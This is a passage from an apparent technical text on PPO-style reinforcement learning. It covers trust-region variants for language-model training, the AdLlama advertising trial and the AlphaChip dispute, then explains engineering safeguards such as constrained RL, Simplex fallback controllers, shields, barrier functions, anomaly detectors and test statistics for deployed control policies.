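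The common remedy is to cap k, often at 2, and most major open-source training programs now offer this. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident:

1 + λ(1 − p)

where λ sets how much disagreement to allow. In tests on three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks. It needs care, though. For very confident tokens the cap came so close to 1 that it was reacting to rounding errors in the stored probabilities, and average accuracy fell from 34.78 to 29.02 per cent until the researchers set a minimum width.

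Even a well-chosen cap leaves another bias. Adding the same amount to every advantage doesn't change the average update when a policy trains on its own tokens, but it can when another program chose them. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 in the training program, but the generating program picks the first 60 per cent of the time. If both have an advantage of 1, the policy should stay as it is, because neither token is better. Instead, training pushes up the first token's probability 60 times for every 40 times it pushes up the second's, and the policy drifts towards the generating program's probabilities.

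Marek and Ryabinin's *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes this drift by subtracting the expected push. Storing the probability of every token would take too much space, so the program records only the probabilities of the most likely tokens and approximates the rest. Lambert reports that many leading labs quietly use the method. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data.

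### A few bad updates

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested which safeguards prevent collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so with a stable algorithm it should eventually solve them all. They used a very low learning rate, as is usual for language models.

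Methods with no limit on policy changes still collapsed as the mismatch between the two programs grew during training. Capping the correction made them collapse sooner. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap mostly affects rare tokens, whose ratios vary most, and that the model therefore learns less from them. Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because a cap that was loosest for unlikely tokens outperformed a fixed one.

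A version of PPO with clipping also collapsed. As is common practice, it measured policy changes against probabilities that the training program had recalculated, rather than the original ones from the program that generated the text. To check that this was the cause, Qi and colleagues made the same change to a stable method, which then collapsed too. Using the original probabilities also avoids the recalculation, which they estimated at about 25 per cent of training costs.

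They then looked for the smallest safeguard that would work. To a method with no limits on updates, they added one rule, which blocked an update only if the answer had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Training became stable, although the rule blocked at most 0.5 per cent of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent the collapse. The instability therefore came from updates that drastically reduced the probability of tokens to which the model had given a high probability.

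### Rare and common tokens

PPO's clipping can allow large changes in a token's probability, because it limits the ratio between the new and old probabilities and not the difference. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far beyond the usual limit of 1.2, although only about one percentage point of probability has moved. Another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a drop of 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the lower limit of 0.8. A drop like that is serious in a long answer, because a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 writes 100 of them in a row about 37 per cent of the time, but at 0.80 it almost never does.

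A language model chooses from many thousands of tokens, most of which are rare at any given point, so PPO's strict limit on rare tokens matters more than it does in a game with a few buttons. Developers have tried several replacements for this limit. DAPO raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets a token with a probability of 0.01 reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. CISPO caps a token's weight but never sets its gradient to zero, so rare tokens that matter for reasoning still affect training.

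GSPO limits a whole answer at once. It averages the logarithms of the token ratios and converts the result back into a ratio, so that long and short answers are comparable. The limits on this averaged ratio are extremely narrow. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.5 and every other token has a ratio of 1, the answer passes the upper limit, and the whole answer may lose its gradient.

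Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), directly limits how much a token's probability can change. The table gives typical settings from Lambert's comparison.

| Method | Quantity limited | Typical limits | Effect beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ratio for each token | 0.8 to 1.2 | The token's gradient becomes zero |
| DAPO | Ratio for each token | 0.8 to 1.28 | The token's gradient becomes zero |
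| GSPO | Average ratio over the answer | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | The answer's gradient becomes zero |
| CISPO | Weight of each token | At most 2 | The token keeps its gradient with a capped weight |
| DPPO | Change in each token's probability | At most 0.2 | The token's gradient becomes zero |

In all of these methods except CISPO, the gradient vanishes only if the update would move the policy further away.

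DPPO learned faster than a version of GRPO with a raised upper limit and reached higher scores in five large experiments, four of them on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. GRPO and CISPO each collapsed in at least one setting. DPPO still judges each token separately, though, and *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position in an answer.

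Nor does DPPO restore a useful guarantee of improvement. Qi and colleagues adapted TRPO's bound to answers of T tokens, and the penalty is

2RT(T − 1)D²

where R is the largest possible reward and D the largest total variation distance at any token. For 1,000 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and a distance of only 0.01, the penalty is about 200, whereas the average reward cannot change by more than 2. A second version of the bound uses average distances. It gives a penalty of 4 if the average distance is 0.001 per token, which is still too large to guarantee anything.

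### When good answers disappear

Looser limits can also make a model's answers less varied. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues removed the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the lower limit, so that bad tokens could become much less probable, gave the fastest learning at first, but then variety collapsed and performance dropped. Removing only the upper limit preserved variety but barely sped up learning. Removing both made training fast and stable.

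Less variety is harmless if the model loses only bad answers. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study what happens when it loses the best ones. They define a model's *coverage* as 1 divided by the probability of a best answer, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. A model that gives a best answer one time in six has a coverage of 6, which means a user would need six attempts on average to get one.

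Training can make coverage much worse while the average reward rises. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.17, and a nearly equivalent answer earns 0.9 and has a probability of 0.5. Thousands of worthless answers share the rest. The average reward is 0.62. In the simplest policy gradient method, each answer has its own adjustable score, which rises in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

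This is 0.065 for the best answer and 0.14 for the second-best. The second-best answer gains so much faster that the best answer's probability falls slightly, even though the average reward rises.

In this small example the loss is temporary, because the second-best answer stops gaining probability once the average reward reaches 0.9. Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which the loss is much larger. Coverage starts at 6 or lower, but before training comes within ε of the highest possible reward, it passes through policies whose coverage grows exponentially with 1/√ε. Dividing ε by four doubles the exponent. The best answer becomes so improbable that it barely affects the gradient, and the reward stays on a plateau for an exponentially long time. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate score for every answer, so neither noise nor shared weights causes the plateau.

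A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent this. To let the policy get close to the best reward, the penalty has to be weak, and a weak penalty starts pulling back only after coverage has already collapsed. Huang and colleagues propose a strong penalty whose reference policy is periodically reset to the latest policy. Each stage then makes a small and easy improvement, and the improvements add up. If every stage found its exact optimum, the remaining gap after T resets would be at most

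log(initial coverage) ÷ (ηT)

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. With an initial coverage of 6 and η = 1, about 180 resets bring the policy within 0.01 of the best reward.

Huang and colleagues proved that a simplified PPO with such resets avoids coverage collapse, and their proof doesn't need clipping. Adding clipping reduces the amount of data needed if some ratios become very large, but it doesn't make the optimisation easier. Their clipping limits, about 0.14 and 7.4, are much wider than usual.

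The collapse theorem covers the basic policy gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build, applied to one constructed problem. It does not show how often real models lose their best answers. The positive result for PPO without clipping assumes a model that adjusts only the weights on fixed features, and the result with clipping assumes that each stage produces a nearly optimal policy. DeepSeek and other developers already use the remedy of resetting the reference policy during training. But resetting removes the limit on total distance from the original model, which could make overoptimisation worse if the reward is faulty.

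### Meta's advertising trial

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a PPO-trained model on paying customers. Meta's advertising software includes a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of each ad. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

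The tool's original model had learned to imitate a curated set of ads. Jiang and colleagues used PPO to further train an improved version, based on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and called the result AdLlama. They built the reward model from past ads that were identical except for their text, and labelled the version with more clicks per view as the better one. A reward model that predicted each text's click rate directly worked less well because it was worse at ranking similar texts.

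The full reward combined the reward model's score with the usual KL penalty. Jiang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty proportional to the text's length, because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

The experiment ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. Over the ten weeks, the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The main outcome was each advertiser's click-through rate (clicks divided by views) on ads in Facebook's mobile feed that were meant to prompt an immediate response.

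| Outcome | Imitation model | AdLlama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | About 3.1% | About 3.3% | +6.7% (p = 0.0296) |
| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% (p < 0.01) |
| Ads per advertiser | – | – | No significant change |

The improvement is about two extra clicks per thousand views. Its size is quite uncertain, since the reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 13 per cent. Several other statistical models gave similar results, and the number of views did not change significantly.

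Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the highway result. Differences in advertisers' skill, budget or industry could not systematically favour one model, and the two groups were well balanced on the characteristics Meta recorded. The trial therefore isolates the effect of giving advertisers AdLlama instead of the imitation model.

The comparison does not isolate PPO's effect, because AdLlama differed from the imitation model in both training method and data. Only AdLlama learned from clicks. Supervised training on the most-clicked ads might have achieved the same improvement, as might using the reward model to choose the best of several suggestions. Advertisers with AdLlama also ran more variations, which gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, so better writing may not explain all of the improvement.

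Advertisers in the two groups also competed for the same users. If some of AdLlama's extra clicks would otherwise have gone to ads in the other group, the gain would be smaller once every advertiser had the new model.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real goal is purchases, but they used clicks as a proxy because purchases are too rare and the purchase rate is too noisy. More clicks need not mean more sales. For example, if 3,100 people click and 5 per cent of them buy, the advertiser makes 155 sales. If a more enticing text attracts 3,300 people but only 4.6 per cent buy, sales fall to 152. The trial also did not measure whether Facebook's users liked the ads, and Jiang and colleagues say future versions should consider the variety of ads on the platform.

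### Google's chip-layout dispute

Google's chip-layout system, later named AlphaChip, has had no comparable randomised test, and specialists still disagree about how good it is. A policy trained with PPO places a chip's large components, called *macros*, on a grid one at a time. Another program then places the many small components, and the policy receives a single reward based on estimates of wire length, congestion and density. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers in under six hours.

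Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI processors. This is good evidence that its engineers found the layouts usable. It does not show that another method would have done worse, and outsiders cannot check this because the designs are confidential.

In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to test the system on public designs, using the code Google had released and reconstructing some missing parts. Google's system generally did worse than both a commercial layout tool and simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones to keep. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then working for a company that sells layout software, also criticised the original paper's comparisons and its lack of public data.

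Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not run the method as published. The original system was first trained on other chip designs, whereas the San Diego team trained it from scratch on each new one. According to Google's researchers, the team also used about a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early and tested on older chip technology. These objections are serious because a PPO policy with too little experience may be far from its best. But Google had not released a pretrained model when the San Diego team ran its tests, and Google's public instructions reported results from training from scratch.

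*Nature* added a note to the paper in 2023 warning that its performance claims were in question, and Kahng withdrew the favourable commentary he had written for the journal. In September 2024 *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum from the researchers, and Google released a pretrained model. *Nature*'s decision left the paper in place but did not settle whether AlphaChip is better than the alternatives. Settling that would require a test on modern designs that both sides can inspect, with pretraining for AlphaChip, equal computing budgets, and experts to tune each competing method.

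## Safeguards placed around a trained policy

PPO does not limit what a machine does once the policy's weights are frozen, so most assurances about a running system come from the limits, monitors and tests that engineers put around the policy. Some teams also build a safety limit into training.

### A limit on average cost

A designer can discourage accidents by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, but nobody can calculate the right penalty in advance. As Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, too small a penalty produces an unsafe policy, and with too large a one the policy may learn nothing. *PPO-Lagrangian* adjusts the penalty during training. It counts unsafe events in a separate signal, the *cost*, and looks for

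max over θ, min over w ≥ 0, of J(θ) − w( C(θ) − d )

where J is the expected return, C the average cost per episode, d the permitted average and w the weight of the penalty. PPO improves the policy at the current w. The program then raises w in proportion to C − d if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 45 and a step size of 0.01, w rises by 0.2.

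Ray and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Across 18 tasks, with three runs on each, PPO-Lagrangian eliminated 97 per cent of the unsafe steps that ordinary PPO took beyond the limit, but it earned only 24 per cent of ordinary PPO's return, and almost no return with the four-legged robot.

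Newer benchmarks show a similar trade-off. On the speed-limit tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98 per cent and the reward by 45 per cent, though during training the cost swung above and below the limit as the penalty adjusted. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs each. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 of the 24 cases, more than any other method, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. PPO's ordinary settings caused some of the lost reward. On one pushing task, narrowing the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two related methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

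A limit on average cost allows individual episodes to exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average of 10 is within a limit of 25. They measured the worst tenth of episodes for several algorithms on a navigation task. Constrained Policy Optimization, a relative of TRPO, had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit even on average, at 55, and its worst tenth averaged 229. Stricter constraints did not help on this task, because the return fell to almost nothing before the worst episodes came within the limit.

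Setting the limit to zero does not eliminate violations either. When Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) did this on seven tasks in *SB-TRPO*, PPO-Lagrangian completed between 45 and 86 per cent of episodes without a violation. With a zero limit, the penalty's weight can only rise because the cost is never negative, so the outcome depends heavily on the weight's starting value. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment even to their own, safer method.

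### Command limits and fallback controllers

*Run-time assurance* refers to mechanisms that check each command before it reaches the machine and change it if necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn and the F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a mechanism does not depend on how the main controller works, so the same proof can cover a pilot, a PPO policy or its retrained successor. The proof relies on a model of the machine, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine differs too much from that model.

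The simplest safeguard replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted one, as was done on Interstate 24 and on the InnoCube satellite. Designers need to know only which commands are acceptable. However, limiting commands does not prevent every unsafe outcome, since a car limited to 30 mph can still hit a wall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not yet broken any rule, although no command can now prevent the crash. A useful monitor therefore has to intervene while recovery is still possible.

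The *Simplex architecture* does this with the high-performance controller, a simpler fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 10 metres, plus 1 metre if the handover takes a tenth of a second, so the monitor must switch to the fallback at least 11 metres from the wall. That distance assumes a dry floor. If the floor is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, a robot whose monitor switches at 11 metres will hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

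*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. They must also prove in advance that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that proof with checks during operation. In its simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

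A simple fallback controller can be less robust than the learned policy it replaces. *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compared a classical controller with four learned ones, including one trained with PPO. When the motors reached their limits and the system also had dynamics missing from the model, the classical controller became unstable, while all four learned ones remained stable. The classical controller had the same settings on every system, so a specialist might have avoided the failure by tuning it for this one. A fallback still needs testing under the conditions likely to trigger a handover, which often include motors at their limits and an inaccurate model.

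### Shields

A *shield* blocks individual actions that could lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds one from a formal safety rule, such as "the water tank never holds less than one litre", and a simplified model with finitely many states. An algorithm treats the model as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the controller can always avoid breaking the rule. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states. It can give the policy a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action that the policy has chosen.

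The model may be coarse, but it must include every behavior of the real environment that matters for safety. If it omits tank leaks, the proof does not cover them. The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns a model with margins for error, and its guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

Shields are harder to design when some risk is unavoidable. A classical shield blocks any action with a tiny chance of eventual failure, which may leave the policy almost no actions to choose from. A common alternative permits actions that add only a little risk, but these risks accumulate over many steps. If an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure each time, repeating it 100 times gives about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one failure.

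*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee such a risk limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability, each room has a shortcut with a 2 per cent chance of a crash, and the overall limit is 1 per cent. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one room is safe, because its overall risk is 1 per cent, but a policy that takes it in both rooms has a 2 per cent risk and is unsafe. In room A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B, so it must either block a safe policy or let an unsafe one through.

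### Control barrier functions

Shields suit systems with a manageable number of states. For continuous motion, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while ensuring that

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

with k a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but ever more slowly as it gets closer.

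For a robot that must stay 1 metre from a wall, h could be its distance from the wall in metres minus 1. With k = 0.5 per second, the filter allows an approach speed of up to 2 metres per second at 5 metres from the wall, 0.5 at 2 metres and zero at 1 metre. If the policy outputs a command to approach at 1 metre per second when the robot is 5 metres away, the filter leaves the command unchanged. This h works only if the robot can change speed almost instantly. With weak brakes, h must also depend on speed, and finding a suitable function for a complicated machine can be difficult.

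The table compares what the safeguards can prove about a running system.

| Safeguard | Knowledge required | What it can prove | For which systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | A measurable cost | Nothing about closed-loop stability | None |
| Command limits | The acceptable range | The response stays bounded | Systems that are stable without control |
| Fallback controller | A model and a region from which the fallback can recover | The system stays in that region and, with a stabilising fallback left in charge, settles at its target | Mainly linear systems and fairly simple nonlinear ones |
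| Shield | A finite model of all safety-relevant behaviour | The system never enters a forbidden state | Systems that a finite model can represent |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | The system stays inside the safe region | Mostly systems whose equations are linear in the command |

Staying inside a region counts as closed-loop stability only in the broad sense, because the system may never reach its goal. For example, a robot can satisfy a barrier function's condition while circling its charging station forever at a safe distance. Proving that the robot reaches the station requires a further condition, such as one based on a Lyapunov function.

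### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Models of the machine do not help when a camera shows something that was absent from training. Engineers can add a detector that scores how unusual each input is, based for example on its distance from the training data or on disagreement between several networks. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system slows down, stops or calls an operator.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar ones. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million inputs will produce 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so over 99 per cent of the alarms are false. At ten inputs a second, that is about 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the number of false alarms but delays the response. It also helps less with camera images, because successive images are so similar that false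 alarms tend to come in runs.

Developers also know the detection rate only for the kinds of unfamiliar input they tried. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs. An input can also mislead the policy even when every detail is familiar. In CoinRun, for example, a level with the coin in a new place contains only ordinary walls, monsters and coins. Detectors can therefore provide useful warnings, but they cannot prove stability for any class of system.

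### How many successful tests are enough

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough successes in a row to bring that chance to 5 per cent or less, which takes about 3/p trials when p is small.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
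|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

By this rule, LeLaR's 13 successful manoeuvres are compatible with a failure rate of up to 21 per cent. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for over 340 years. Aviation therefore also relies on proofs, independent backups and analysis of components.

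The trials must also be independent. If a robot completes 100 runs on each of 30 floors, and success depends almost entirely on the floor, the 3,000 runs amount to only 30 trials and cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. The result applies only to the conditions tested, so 3,000 runs without failure in a simulator show only how the policy performs in that simulator. Retraining produces a new policy, and the trials must start again, which is a serious burden for a product that updates its model every few hours.

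Staged release limits harm while a team gathers evidence about the policy. The team can begin in *shadow mode*, where the policy computes commands but the old controller still runs the machine. This can reveal software faults before the policy controls anything, but it records only the states that the old controller reaches, not those the new policy would reach. The team then gives the policy control of a few machines and expands step by step. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 per cent, so the team should move to a stage of 3,000 runs only if it could tolerate 30 failures. Each stage also needs a quick way to restore the previous version.

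Engineering standards call for this kind of evidence but do not prescribe a training algorithm, and a smooth PPO training curve would do little to show that a system meets them. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that occur without any component failing, such as a perception system misjudging an unusual scene. It calls for developers to reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and to search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles, including for training data, testing and monitoring after release. UL 4600 calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. For uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes how to put a monitor and a backup around a function too complex to verify by ordinary means.

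### What safeguards cost

Safeguards reduce performance in ordinary conditions as well as in emergencies. A robot that must always be able to stop on a wet floor will drive slowly even when the floor is dry. False alarms also interrupt operation. Some machines cannot stop safely.

Handovers also introduce faults that neither controller has alone. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over, so one false alarm can end the mission. If the monitor returns control too readily, the policy may immediately steer back towards the same boundary, and the machine can jerk as control switches back and forth. Requiring a wider margin before returning control reduces this but keeps the slower fallback in control for longer.

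A safeguard also changes the system the policy controls. If engineers add a speed limit after training, the policy may keep requesting speeds above the limit and encounter states that were absent from its training rollouts. In an experiment in *FAITH* (2026), PPO earned less reward and was slightly less safe when its training left out the effect of a safety filter.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) found that training with the safeguard in place helps methods that learn only from fresh data, such as PPO, more than methods that reuse old data, but warned that policies can come to depend on the safeguard. A robot whose filter always brakes in time has no incentive to learn to brake, and it will hit the wall if the filter fails. Developers can penalise each intervention during training and test the policy with the filter switched off, in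 a simulator or behind a physical barrier.

The program must also record interventions correctly. If a shield replaces "forward" with "stop" but the program stores "forward", PPO will credit "forward" with the reward that stopping earned. Limiting the policy to permitted actions before it chooses avoids this, provided the program stores the probabilities calculated under that limit.
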